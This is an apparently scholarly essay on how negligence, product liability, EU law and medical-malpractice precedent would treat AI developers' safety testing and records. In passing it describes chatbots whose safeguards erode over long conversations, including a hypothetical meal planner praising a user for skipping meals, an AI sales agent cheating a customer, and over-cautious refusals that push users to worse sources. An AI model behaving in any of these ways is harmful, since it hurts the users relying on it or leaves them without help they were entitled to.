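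In California, negligence plaintiffs can lose if they can't prove that better precautions would have prevented the harm. In *Saelzer v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), attackers assaulted a delivery worker at an apartment complex that had broken gates and, she said, too few guards. She lost because her attackers might have been tenants, so she couldn't show that better security would have kept them out. Victims of a criminal who used an AI model could face the same difficulty, because even with better safeguards the criminal might have found a way past them or used another model.

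Weil's pessimism is therefore most convincing when a stranger misuses a model. Ramakrishnan's optimism fits better when the model itself behaved badly and the plaintiff has strong evidence that the developer was careless. But the need for that evidence makes the developer's records more valuable, because judges relax the burden of proving causation mainly for plaintiffs who have shown a serious breach, and juries usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict. A file that persuades the court that the developer was careful can thus also make causation harder to prove.

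Strict liability reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a child with an existing mental illness dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot, and the evidence on what caused the death is unclear. In a negligence case, proof that the developer was careless might persuade the judge to let a jury decide. Ramakrishnan expects that judges may still consider carelessness under strict liability, without saying so. He also suggests, more speculatively, that they might dismiss more of these cases for weak evidence of causation. Either way, some families could still need evidence about the developer's safety work.

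### The practices compared

Safety work that prevents injuries can save a developer money under any of the rules. The table covers only its use as evidence.

| Practice | Negligence | Design defect | Pure strict liability | Sign of work done for show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Help show whether the danger was foreseeable and whether the developer looked for it | Compare the model with a safer version | No defence, but may help show whether the model caused the harm | The developer wrote the tests and published only the best scores |
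| Red-teaming | Proves that the developer knew of a flaw, and helps the developer if it made a repair | An unused repair can serve as the alternative design | No defence, and a known flaw left open can support punitive damages | The listed attacks fail, but slight variations still work |
| Interpretability | Custom rarely requires it, and judges may exclude it as unproven | A working monitor could serve as the alternative design | No defence, but may help show what caused the model's behaviour | The findings concern harmless behaviour and changed nothing in the model |

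## What product liability cases say about testing and standards

In a negligence case, jurors judge the company, but in a product liability case they should judge only the product. If courts followed that rule strictly, Filer's signed minutes would be worthless in a product liability trial. How closely they follow it depends on the kind of defect the plaintiff alleges and on what the judge lets the jury see.

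Suppose a company sells a chatbot that plans meals. Before release, it passed all 5,000 of the company's test conversations, none longer than ten messages, and the testing met an industry standard. After three weeks of daily use, the chatbot begins to praise a woman with an eating disorder for skipping meals, and she ends up in hospital. Suppose also that the court treats the chatbot as a product, as the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* did.

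### Three kinds of defect

American courts recognise manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. The rule for manufacturing defects is the strictest. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable even if it took every possible care, so proof of careful inspection is no defence. In one California case, a porous metal hasp broke when a bread truck crashed, and the trays the hasp should have held slid forward and pushed the driver through the windshield.

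Few injuries from AI models fit this category, because a developer can copy a model almost perfectly. If the company had mistakenly put an old, unsafe version on one server, anyone that version injured would have an easy case. The woman could also argue that the chatbot departed from its intended design, because the company's published rules forbid it to encourage disordered eating. A court that agreed would make developers strictly liable whenever a model broke its developer's rules. Courts would have good reason to reject this argument, since every copy of the chatbot has the flaw, which is usually a sign of a design defect.

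Design is harder to judge, as *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978) shows. Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. His coworkers shouted at him to jump, and some of the lumber hit him as he scrambled away. His experts said the loader needed a seat belt, a roll bar and outriggers (arms that brace a machine against the ground). The defence experts replied that outriggers were unnecessary on suitable ground and that a seat belt would have made it harder to escape.

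The jury found for the defendants, but the California Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had told jurors that a defective design must be "unreasonably dangerous". The court held that a design is defective if it fails either of two tests. Under the consumer expectations test, the product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in any intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, which other states call risk-utility, the benefits of the design must outweigh its dangers. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

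Passing 5,000 tests doesn't help the company much under the consumer expectations test. People don't expect a meal planner to praise starvation, and test results they have never seen don't change that. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court reserved the consumer expectations test for cases in which users can tell from everyday experience how safe the product should be. The woman can argue that anyone who reads the conversation can see what went wrong, while the company can argue that only experts understand the trade-offs in building a filter. She probably has the better argument, but it would be weaker if the chatbot had instead given her bad advice about how two medicines interact.

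The risk-utility test is close to negligence because it works much like Learned Hand's formula. The product liability volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is even closer to negligence. Its section 2 requires the plaintiff to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. Ramakrishnan calls the principles on defective design and warnings "highly negligence-like".

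One remaining difference between strict liability and negligence is whether jurors can count harm the company had no reason to expect, which matters for a model that passed its tests. Suppose the company could have prevented two hospital stays a year, each costing $400,000, by making the chatbot reread its safety rules every ten messages, at a cost of $300,000 a year. The design fails the risk-utility test if jurors count the full $800,000. But if the company's tests reasonably led it to expect only $100,000 of harm a year, a negligence court would excuse the company, and a court that counted only foreseeable risks probably would too. The company would probably lose in California, where jurors can weigh the danger with hindsight.

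The third kind of defect is a missing or inadequate warning, for which even strict liability depends on what people could have known. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (Panelli, 1991), the California Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must prove the risk was known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when the manufacturer made and distributed the product. A manufacturer may therefore defend itself with evidence of the state of the art at that time. The same court applied this rule to prescription drugs in *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996).

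This is still stricter than negligence, because a manufacturer that didn't warn about a knowable risk can't defend itself by arguing that a reasonable company would have done the same. A low probability of harm may not excuse it either. In a case about a polio vaccine that gave the disease to about one person in a million, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that such a small risk needed no warning. A developer that finds one potentially fatal failure in a million conversations might therefore have to warn about it.

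The company could argue that it didn't know its chatbot changed over long conversations. It would have more trouble arguing that nobody could have known, because OpenAI has publicly acknowledged the same weakness in its own safeguards. A warning is easy to add but may not make anyone safer, because someone deep in an eating disorder would struggle to notice that a chatbot has started to agree with her too much.

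### Whether jurors learn that the product met a standard

The company also has proof that its testing met an industry standard. Courts disagree about whether jurors in a design defect case should see that proof.

Michael Sullivan was on a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed and he fell through. Two spring-loaded pins secured the platform, and Sullivan argued that a worker could accidentally turn them out of position during normal use. An expert for the manufacturer, Werner, said that most manufacturers used this kind of pin and that the scaffold met federal workplace safety rules and an industry standard. The trial judge excluded all evidence about the standards. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether the federal safety agency inspected every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider the agency. When they asked to examine a scaffold, the defence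 lawyers first covered its certification stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the judgment. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Justice Mundy (2023) reasoned that proof of compliance shows how the manufacturer behaved and what a standards body would think of the product, neither of which helps a jury weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Because "all possible care" is no defence under strict liability, evidence of the seller's care can only distract jurors. But Mundy thought the features that make a product compliant are presumably admissible. Werner could have presented evidence of how well the pins worked, provided it didn't mention who had approved them.

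The decision is less secure than it looks, because only two of the other five justices who heard the case joined Mundy's opinion. A fourth justice agreed with the result but, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence*, thought the record was inadequate to settle the legal question. The other two dissented. As that title suggests, nearly every other state admits at least some evidence of this kind.

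California is one of them. William Kim was driving a 2005 Toyota Tundra pickup on a wet mountain road when, he said, an oncoming vehicle crossed into his lane. He swerved, lost control and went over the edge, and his injuries left him quadriplegic. The Kims argued that the truck was defective because stability control, a system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was optional rather than standard. Their expert put the cost at $300 to $350 a truck. A Toyota engineer had recommended making it standard, and Toyota already did so on some of its sport-utility vehicles. But a Toyota manager testified that no other company offered it on a 2005 pickup, even as an option. The jury found for Toyota.

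The Kims appealed, arguing that jurors should not have heard what other manufacturers did. Earlier California decisions, including *Grimshaw v. Ford*, supported them. Justice Kruger (2018), in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp*, took a middle position. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by using industry custom to show that it acted reasonably, since a whole industry may be selling an unsafe product. But custom can be relevant to whether the design was as safe as it should have been, because rival companies may have researched safety, cost and usefulness themselves. The trial judge can exclude the evidence if it would mislead the jury or waste time, and must explain its limited purpose to jurors if the other side asks.

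Justice Dato agreed that Toyota should win but worried about the reasoning. Dato compared evidence of industry practice to telling jurors that a product had won the Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval but not what the seal required. Jurors would have to guess whether anyone had weighed the right risks. In closing, Toyota's lawyer told the jury that if the Kims were right, every pickup without standard stability control was defective and there were "a lot of ticking time bombs out there". Dato's concern applies here because the lawyer was inviting jurors to trust the industry without asking how its members made their choices.

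Mundy's distinction suits AI well. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certificate under it describes the company's conduct, so a Pennsylvania judge who followed Mundy would exclude it. A measured failure rate describes the model, so the judge would probably admit it. The company could then tell jurors that its chatbot passed 5,000 conversations, and the woman's expert could point out that they were all short. In the earlier example, if the file were kept from the credulous court and the jury then cleared a careless developer only one time in ten, the total cost of doing paperwork alone would rise from $12 million to $47 million.

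Werner objected that without such evidence jurors must guess or rely on paid experts. The objection is fair if the standard rests on serious research. If a public institute had spent two years working out how to test chatbots on people with eating disorders, for example, jurors could learn something from its work, though an expert could also explain the test and the results without mentioning the institute's approval. Excluding the approval does more good than harm if it mainly rewards good record-keeping.

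In California, the company would have to show that the industry's practice is relevant to the chatbot's design. If five developers all use short test conversations because four of them copied the first, their agreement is little better evidence than one developer's opinion. Evidence that two rivals had tried a safeguard for long conversations and dropped it because the model began refusing ordinary questions about food would be much stronger. Whether every developer publishes a system card is irrelevant to whether a safer design was possible.

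Plaintiffs can use industry custom too. The Kims relied on the sport-utility vehicles much as the Raines rely on OpenAI's protection of song lyrics. If most rival chatbots already had a safeguard for long conversations, the woman could ask jurors to infer that it was practical. In Pennsylvania, she could presumably do this only by describing the safeguard itself.

Plaintiffs also have some control over what jurors hear about the defendant's conduct, because they can drop a negligence claim. Sullivan withdrew his at trial, and the Kims dropped theirs before trial. Keeping the claim makes the company's care relevant, so its policies and certificates will probably be admitted as evidence. A plaintiff who sues only over the design can keep out much of this evidence, at least in Pennsylvania, but may also lose the chance to show that the company was careless. That would hurt the Raines, who want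 jurors to hear about a rushed week of testing. It would help someone suing Filer, because the company's conduct looks much better than its chatbot.

### Whether failing to test is a wrong in itself

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation from 1936 to 1969. He said he blew asbestos dust out of his nose by the handful at the end of a day's work. He developed asbestosis, a lung disease, and then mesothelioma, a cancer, and died before his case came to trial. The jury found six manufacturers strictly liable because they hadn't warned him of the danger.

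In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, a federal appeals court applying Texas law upheld the verdict. Judge Wisdom (1973) wrote that the law holds a manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert. The manufacturer must keep up with the science and test its product, and the more dangerous the product might be, the more research it must do. It can't just wait for others to warn of a danger. According to the evidence, none of the manufacturers had ever tested how their insulation affected the people who installed it.

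In 1945, researchers examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had done the work for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. Twenty years later, a study of 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union found signs of asbestosis in almost half. The meal planner's tests have the same flaw as the shipyard study, because they stopped before the problem had time to develop. Under Wisdom's rule, the company would probably be held responsible for what it would have learned from longer tests.

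Mildred Valentine lost her California case against a breast implant manufacturer in 1999 even though most of the jurors thought the company had been careless about testing. She received silicone implants in 1975 and learned about a year later that she had lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. Over two trials, juries cleared the manufacturer of negligent design and manufacture and of strict liability for failing to warn. In the second trial, nine of the twelve jurors found the manufacturer negligent in testing or inspecting the implants, but only eight thought this had caused her illness, one fewer than a verdict required. The judge then ruled for the manufacturer.

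The appeal court agreed. Justice Reardon (1999), in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, reasoned that companies test products to find dangers, which they can then remove or warn about. On this reasoning, skipping a test can't hurt anyone if the product is safely designed, safely made and sold with adequate warnings. Valentine argued that long-term tests would have uncovered dangers that science didn't yet know about. Reardon refused to base liability on "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done".

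The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Both judges treated testing as a way to find out what a manufacturer should have warned about, and both held the manufacturer to the best scientific knowledge. But the facts were very different. Proper tests would have shown that asbestos was killing insulation workers. By Valentine's second trial, more than thirty controlled studies had looked for a link between implants and diseases of this kind, and none had found a statistically significant one.

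Reardon's and Wisdom's rules do differ over dangers that only the manufacturer could have discovered. Any laboratory could study silicone, but outsiders usually can't study a model before its release, so its particular flaws may be unknown to science. Read literally, Reardon's rule would let a developer avoid testing its model and then argue that the danger was unknown. A California court could prevent this by describing the danger more generally. For example, researchers know that safeguards can fail in long conversations, even if nobody has tested this chatbot for that failure. But a developer whose model fails in a new way would still be better off under Reardon's rule than under Wisdom's.

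Reardon's rule matters less if the woman sues over the design, because her expert can run the missing test on the chatbot now. She doesn't need to prove that the company should have run it.

In August 2026, the California Supreme Court considered a related argument in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (Groban, 2026). People who had taken an HIV drug alleged that Gilead had shelved a safer one in 2004 to protect its profits, and that the older drug had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They accepted that the older drug wasn't defective. The court held that a company selling such a drug has no duty to its users to pursue an alternative that hasn't been through large trials. The only trial comparing the two drugs in people had lasted two weeks and involved thirty patients, and the court thought this was far too little evidence to show which was safer. It also doubted that a manufacturer can ever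 be negligent over a product without a defect, but left that question open.

A developer that abandons a promising alignment method could cite this decision. If its current model isn't defective, a plaintiff who says it should have finished the research would have a difficult case in California, which further weakens the incentive to do long-term research. But the plaintiffs in *Gilead* were at a disadvantage because California doesn't apply strict liability to the design of prescription drugs. Someone injured by a chatbot could argue that the abandoned method was a feasible alternative design, and that the model was defective without it. She would still have to show that the method worked, and a brief, small experiment might not convince a jury.

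### The new European rules

European countries have had strict liability for defective products since a 1985 directive, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces it for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software. The new directive covers an AI system whether it runs on the user's own device or in the cloud, unless it is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some lost data and damaged property. They can't claim for purely financial loss, so the customer cheated by Ramakrishnan's AI sales agent would recover nothing under the directive either.

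If the company released its meal planner in November 2026, the old rules would apply until it substantially changed the model. The directive would then treat the changed version as newly placed on the market.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and until a country does so, its people can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. That might bring a chatbot within an old definition of a product, but it couldn't override clear words in a national statute. For a while, a person's rights may depend on which country's law applies.

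A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This definition resembles California's consumer expectations test. A product can be defective even if it passed all its testing. Courts must take account of relevant safety requirements, so the company can tell a German or French judge that the meal planner met a standard, but it can still lose.

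The bigger change for many countries concerns evidence, since most of them have nothing like American discovery. Under the directive, someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The woman could argue that praising someone for not eating is an obvious malfunction in a meal planner.

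A further presumption applies to complicated products. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or its link to the injury after disclosure, she needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely. This helps claimants more than an American reader might expect, because judges in some European countries normally have to be convinced of a fact before accepting it.

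The company can rebut all of these presumptions, so records matter again. The rebuttal would need evidence about the model, such as replays of the woman's conversations. Minutes of safety meetings would be of little use. A developer that kept no test results has none to withhold, so it avoids the presumption for failing to disclose them, but it would struggle to rebut the others.

The company could also try the defence for undiscoverable risks, but it would have to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's highest court held that this means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's usual practice. Passing every test in an industry standard therefore isn't enough. The defence would fail for the meal planner, because the company could have discovered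 the problem by running longer test conversations. Some countries may not offer the defence at all. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the old directive, and the new one lets countries keep such rules.

It is unclear how the defence would apply to a rarer failure. Almost any flaw in a model would turn up eventually if someone ran enough conversations, so a court that took "discover" literally would hardly ever accept the defence. If the court instead asked what a feasible amount of testing would have found, a developer that had tested widely and honestly would have a much better chance of succeeding. The defence would then reward real testing, but the court would have to decide how much testing was enough, as it would in a negligence case.

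The date when courts measure that knowledge could affect how developers release their models. The directive also counts what people learn while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, including while the manufacturer can still supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may keep control for years. A flaw that nobody could have found at launch may be well known by the time it injures someone, so the developer has reason to keep testing and repairing the model. A developer that publishes the weights and stops supporting the model may be able to argue that its control ended much earlier.

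## What medical malpractice shows about custom, records and accuracy

Medical malpractice is negligence by a doctor, nurse or hospital, and it is the closest available test of how a negligence rule would work for AI developers. Medical work is specialised, jurors need experts to explain it, and much of the evidence comes from records that the defendant wrote. For most of the twentieth century, American courts also let doctors set their own standard of care, an arrangement some people have suggested for AI developers. Researchers have compared the outcomes of malpractice claims with the opinions of independent doctors, which gives some idea of how accurate a negligence system can be.

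### A profession that set its own standard

*The T.J. Hooper* established that, in an ordinary negligence case, following custom doesn't prove that a defendant was careful. The same rule applied to doctors at the beginning of the twentieth century. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes how doctors' legal privileges grew with their social status, until the law counted a doctor as careful for doing what other doctors usually did.

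Judges gave two reasons for letting doctors set their own standard. They thought lay jurors should not condemn a practice that most doctors followed, and they trusted doctors to put patients before money. In a 1985 case against Volkswagen, Arizona's highest court used the second reason to explain why car engineers may not do the same. It trusted doctors to act "with primary regard to the protection of the public". AI developers are much more like a carmaker than a doctor, so this reason hardly applies to them. Peters doubts that it still applies to doctors, since those who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order far more tests from it than other doctors do.

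A custom standard protects whatever is common, even if it doesn't work. In 2017, the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed a decision under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". If courts treated AI developers this way, running the same tests as every other developer would count as due care, even if those tests never found anything. The standard can also punish improvement. University doctors told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" and keep using a discredited treatment than to abandon it. Mender would face the same risk if it replaced the industry's usual tests with better ones of its own.

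The best-known case rejecting medical custom is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen two eye specialists for years, mostly about her contact lenses, before one of them measured her eye pressure in October 1968. By then, at 32, she had lost most of her sight to glaucoma, in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession didn't require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that age has the disease. The jury found for the doctors.

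The court reversed the judgment. Justice Hunter called the test simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and held that not giving it was negligent as a matter of law, leaving a jury to decide only the damages. Hunter didn't work out whether testing everyone was worth the cost. At $10 a test, finding one case among younger patients would cost $250,000, plus the cost of following up false alarms. That may be a fair price for someone's sight, but it would be much less obviously so at $100 a test.

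Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. Utter thought the court was really deciding whether an innocent patient or a doctor who could have prevented the harm should bear the loss, which came close to strict liability. Utter was willing to impose liability on that basis where a simple, well-known and harmless test gives a definitive answer, early treatment works, and the damage is otherwise irreversible.

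Few AI evaluations meet those conditions. Running 500 long test conversations about suicide is cheap and harmless, but the results aren't definitive, and retraining may not fix the problem. *Helling* would be most useful against a developer that skipped a well-known test for a flaw it knew how to repair. It wouldn't help a plaintiff who complains that the whole field lacks a reliable method.

Washington's legislature later required doctors to show the care of a "reasonably prudent" provider. The state's highest court read those words as adopting the principle of *Helling*, according to LexPlug's *Harris v. Groth*. Peters found that about 40% of states had moved to a reasonable-doctor standard by 2000, though others, such as Nebraska, have continued to define due care by custom. Even in states that use custom, judges often let experts testify that a treatment was unacceptable without saying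 how common it was. The experts seldom know what share of doctors would have given the same treatment.

The American Law Institute's members approved a restatement of medical malpractice law in May 2024 (*Torts*, 2024). According to Peters, its test is whether comparable doctors would regard the treatment as competent in that situation. An early draft included a presumption that customary practice was good enough, but the drafters removed it after strong objections, mainly from the plaintiffs' side. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) explain in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* that juries may now override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards. They expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

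The new wording would matter a great deal in an AI case. Suppose every developer tests its chatbot only on short conversations, and most of their safety researchers think this is inadequate. If custom sets the standard, a developer that is sued wins by proving that its rivals test the same way. Under the institute's wording, the plaintiff's expert can concede this and still testify that people in the field don't regard such testing as competent.

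### Choi's proposal for AI developers

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, wants courts to focus on the people who build AI systems, because rules about a system's technical features let engineers distance themselves from the harm it does. Choi would start with ordinary negligence, under which a court would expect a developer to know the techniques in common use but not to apply cutting-edge research.

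Choi then suggests that the doctors' custom standard might suit AI better. When doctors disagree about treatment, that standard allows a doctor to follow an established minority school, even if most colleagues disapprove. AI developers would be free to try different approaches to safety while the field is changing quickly. Experts would have to explain in court what companies actually do, which would make the industry less secretive. Courts could still hold a developer liable for obviously unacceptable practices, and Choi recommends listing the worst ones, as some organisations have begun to do for cybersecurity.

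The main objection is that AI safety has no settled professional practice for a court to defer to. Choi acknowledges much of this. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says experts don't agree on reliable ways to measure the qualities it recommends. Software engineers have argued for years about what counts as reasonable practice, with little evidence that any side's methods are safer. Choi sees some reason for optimism because there are few AI developers and they use similar techniques.

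Choi treats the lack of agreement as a reason to defer to custom, because a court can't easily say what developers ought to do. But deference works only if a court can tell an established school from one company's habits. Filer could describe its safety policy and its easy tests as a school of thought. To reject that description, the court would have to ask whether Filer's methods work, which is the question deference was supposed to avoid. A list of unacceptable practices would catch a developer that did no testing, but probably not Filer, which has a policy, a review committee and a published report.

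The institute's new wording is a better model than the one Choi borrows, because it would let outside researchers criticise a practice even if every company follows it. Courts would still need experts whose opinion they could rely on. An expert witness in a surgical case usually has no stake in the hospital being sued, but many of the people who know most about training large models work for the defendant or one of its few competitors.

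Choi also doubts that developers would learn much from strict liability. Strict liability is supposed to make the party with the best information use it, but Choi argues that it only punishes developers who don't know any affordable way to prevent a harm. That is too pessimistic, because a developer with no way to make a model safe can still delay the release or pay for research. Choi accepts that people who think AI isn't ready for the public should prefer strict liability.

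### How often payment follows a mistake

The best evidence on the accuracy of malpractice claims comes from Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*. They drew a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers in four regions of the United States. The claims concerned surgery, childbirth, medication, and missed or late diagnoses. Doctors trained for the study spent an average of 1.6 hours per file and judged, on a six-point scale, whether a medical error had caused the injury.

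Patients received money in 73% of the claims where the reviewer found an injury caused by error. Where the reviewer found an injury but no error, 72% received nothing. The chance of payment rose steadily with the reviewer's confidence, from 19% when there was little or no evidence of error to 84% when error was virtually certain. Patients who were paid without an error also received less, an average of $313,205 compared with $521,560 for those paid after an error.

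Suppose the developer in the earlier $1 billion example faced the same odds, paying 73% of the time if it had skipped the real work and 28% of the time if it had done it. The real work would cut its expected liability from $36.5 million to $5.6 million, a saving of $30.9 million, compared with $30 million under strict liability. A negligence system this accurate would therefore reward the work about as well as strict liability, as long as paperwork didn't affect the odds. But if a $2 million file raised a careless developer's chance of escaping liability from 27% to more than 53%, paperwork alone would again be the cheapest choice.

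Trials produced a different pattern, in which juries usually cleared careful doctors but often excused careless ones too. Only 15% of the claims reached a verdict, and patients won 43% of those that involved an error and 9% of those that didn't. With these odds, the real work would save the developer $19.7 million, slightly less than its $20 million cost. Tried cases aren't typical, since the parties tend to settle the clearer ones, and in this sample claims without an error were more than twice as likely to go to trial.

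Other research on juries supports this. Peters's *Doctors & Juries* (2007), a review of three decades of research, reports that patients win about half of the trials that independent medical reviewers think they should win, but only 10% to 20% of those where their case is weak. It also found that defendants and their experts are better than plaintiffs and theirs at winning verdicts that independent reviewers would reject. Peters suspects that doctors have better lawyers, experts and evidence, and that jurors distrust patients who sue. Jurors who can't choose between two experts also tend to find for the defendant, because the patient has the burden of proof. Filer could therefore win without convincing the jurors that its testing was good, if a respectable expert left them unsure.

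Courts in some countries rely on their own experts. *Medical Liability*, a review of 280 malpractice judgments from the civil court of Rome, found that judges appointed an expert in 260 and fully accepted the expert's findings in 241. In a court like that, a developer would have to use its file to persuade one specialist who works for neither side. If the file misled the specialist, the judge would probably accept the mistaken findings.

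### What the reviewers could see

Studdert's reviewers had the insurer's file and the patient's medical records, but they didn't observe the treatment. If a surgeon had left a mistake out of the notes and nobody had discovered it, the insurer would probably have refused to pay, the reviewer would probably have found no error, and the study would have counted the claim as correctly decided. The 73% and 72% measure how often payment decisions agreed with the judgment of a doctor who had read the same records, so they can't show how often good paperwork hides mistakes from everyone.

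The reviewers also knew how each claim had ended, because Studdert and colleagues couldn't remove that information from the files. They told the reviewers to ignore it, but acknowledge that knowing the result may have made reviewers more likely to find errors in claims that had been paid. That would make the system look more accurate than it was. The reviewers were also looking for medical error, which is close to negligence but not the same.

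To test how consistent the judgements were, a second doctor reviewed a tenth of the files without knowing the first doctor's opinion. The researchers measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.80 for surgery but only 0.42 for missed or late diagnoses. Deciding whether an AI developer should have run another evaluation is more like deciding whether a doctor should have ordered another scan than whether a surgeon cut the wrong artery, so courts will probably find it similarly hard.

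### The claims that nobody brings

An older and much smaller study suggests that malpractice litigation is less accurate. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched New York hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims and found 51 claims. Brennan, Sox and Burstin (1996), in *Relation between negligent adverse events and the outcomes of medical-malpractice litigation*, reported their outcomes ten years later. Plaintiffs succeeded in 10 of the 24 cases where reviewers had found no injury from treatment, 6 of the 13 with an injury but no negligence, and 5 of the 9 with a negligent injury. The severity of the patient's disability predicted payment, but negligence didn't.

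Courts that treated AI developers this way would resemble the coin-tossing court described earlier, in which neither safety work nor paperwork was worth paying for. But nine negligent cases are far too few to support that conclusion. With 5 successes in 9, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 85%, which includes the 73% that Studdert and colleagues found. Baker (2005) reviewed the New York research in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions* and concluded that a large body of other work contradicts that research's finding about outcomes. Those other studies don't agree closely, though. Studdert and colleagues report that earlier estimates of how often claims without merit led to payment ranged from 16% to 59%.

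The New York research is much more convincing about people who never sue. Localio and colleagues found that only 8 of 280 patients injured by negligence had filed claims. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that about 1.5% of negligent injuries led to claims. Baker considers this finding well supported because studies using very different methods have reached the same conclusion.

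Most of the claims in the New York sample came from patients whose injuries, if they had any, were not caused by negligence. This can happen even if people don't sue at random. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* compares it to screening for a rare disease, where most positive results are false even if the test is good. Suppose negligence injures 100 of 10,000 patients, and 2 of them sue, as do 10 of the other 9,900. Then 10 of the 12 claims have no merit, but a negligently injured patient is still about twenty times as likely to sue as anyone else.

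Such a low rate of claims would weaken either liability rule. If only 1.5% of a developer's victims sued, alignment work that prevented $30 million of harm would save the developer less than half a million dollars under strict liability. Patients often don't realise that a doctor's mistake made them worse, and someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice about medication may not realise that the advice harmed them. The families in the cases against OpenAI could read saved conversations, which made the connection much easier to see. A user who loses money because a model gave slightly worse advice for a year would not find such obvious evidence.

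### Extra tests and avoided patients

Doctors respond to the threat of lawsuits with defensive medicine, which means changing how they treat patients to avoid liability. *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia* distinguishes unnecessary tests and procedures from the avoidance of risky patients. It cites a 2005 survey by Studdert and other researchers, which put the share of high-risk American doctors who practise defensively at 93%. Estimates in other countries range from 6.7% to 99.8%, so the surveys can't all be measuring the same thing.

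Liability isn't the only cause of defensive medicine. *Defensive medicine practices as a result of malpractice claims* surveyed 1,797 Egyptian doctors in early 2023, and 85% said they ordered unnecessary tests. Doctors who had faced a malpractice claim scored about five points higher on a 100-point scale of defensive practice, but so did doctors who had experienced violence at work. Doctors may exaggerate in surveys, since many want laws that make it harder to sue.

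Comparing patients whose doctors face different legal risks gives better evidence. In 1996, the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that hospitals spent less on elderly Americans with serious heart disease after states passed laws that directly reduced malpractice liability, and that these patients did about as well. In 2019, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied the US military's health system, where active-duty personnel can't sue over treatment in military hospitals but their families can. Patients who couldn't sue received somewhat less intensive hospital care, without measurable harm.

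The extra scans and procedures were real, but they seem to have done patients little good. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts this kind of waste when the legal standard is uncertain. AI developers could waste effort in the same way by repeating evaluations whose results they already know. Such tests are hard to classify as paper compliance before anyone has run them, but they take money and staff away from work that would make the model safer. Strict liability gives a developer no reason to run a test that prevents no harm and provides no new information.

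It gives less protection against doctors avoiding risky patients, which 88% of those in the Egyptian survey admitted doing. Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to cause the AI equivalent, over-cautious refusals. The patients still need a doctor, and a user whom a chatbot refuses may turn to a worse source of advice.

The literature review *Defensive medicine through the lens of the managerial perspective* cites an estimate that defensive medicine cost the United States $45.6 billion a year in 2008 dollars, more than 80% of the total cost of medical liability. Any such estimate depends on which tests are judged unnecessary. If this one is roughly right, what doctors do to avoid lawsuits costs far more than the lawsuits themselves.

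### Charts written for lawyers

Nurses rely on medical charts to know what dose a patient has already received, so a hospital that lost its charts would soon hurt someone. By the rough test applied earlier to Filer's minutes, charts are part of real safety work. They are also the main evidence if the patient sues, and this changes what doctors write in them. In *Defensive healthcare practice*, Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues (2024) reviewed 17 studies, based mainly on clinicians' accounts of their own behaviour, and found that defensive motives affect documentation as well as diagnosis and treatment. The motive was often a vague sense of risk, and a doctor who feels that way may write a great deal without a clear idea of what would persuade a court.

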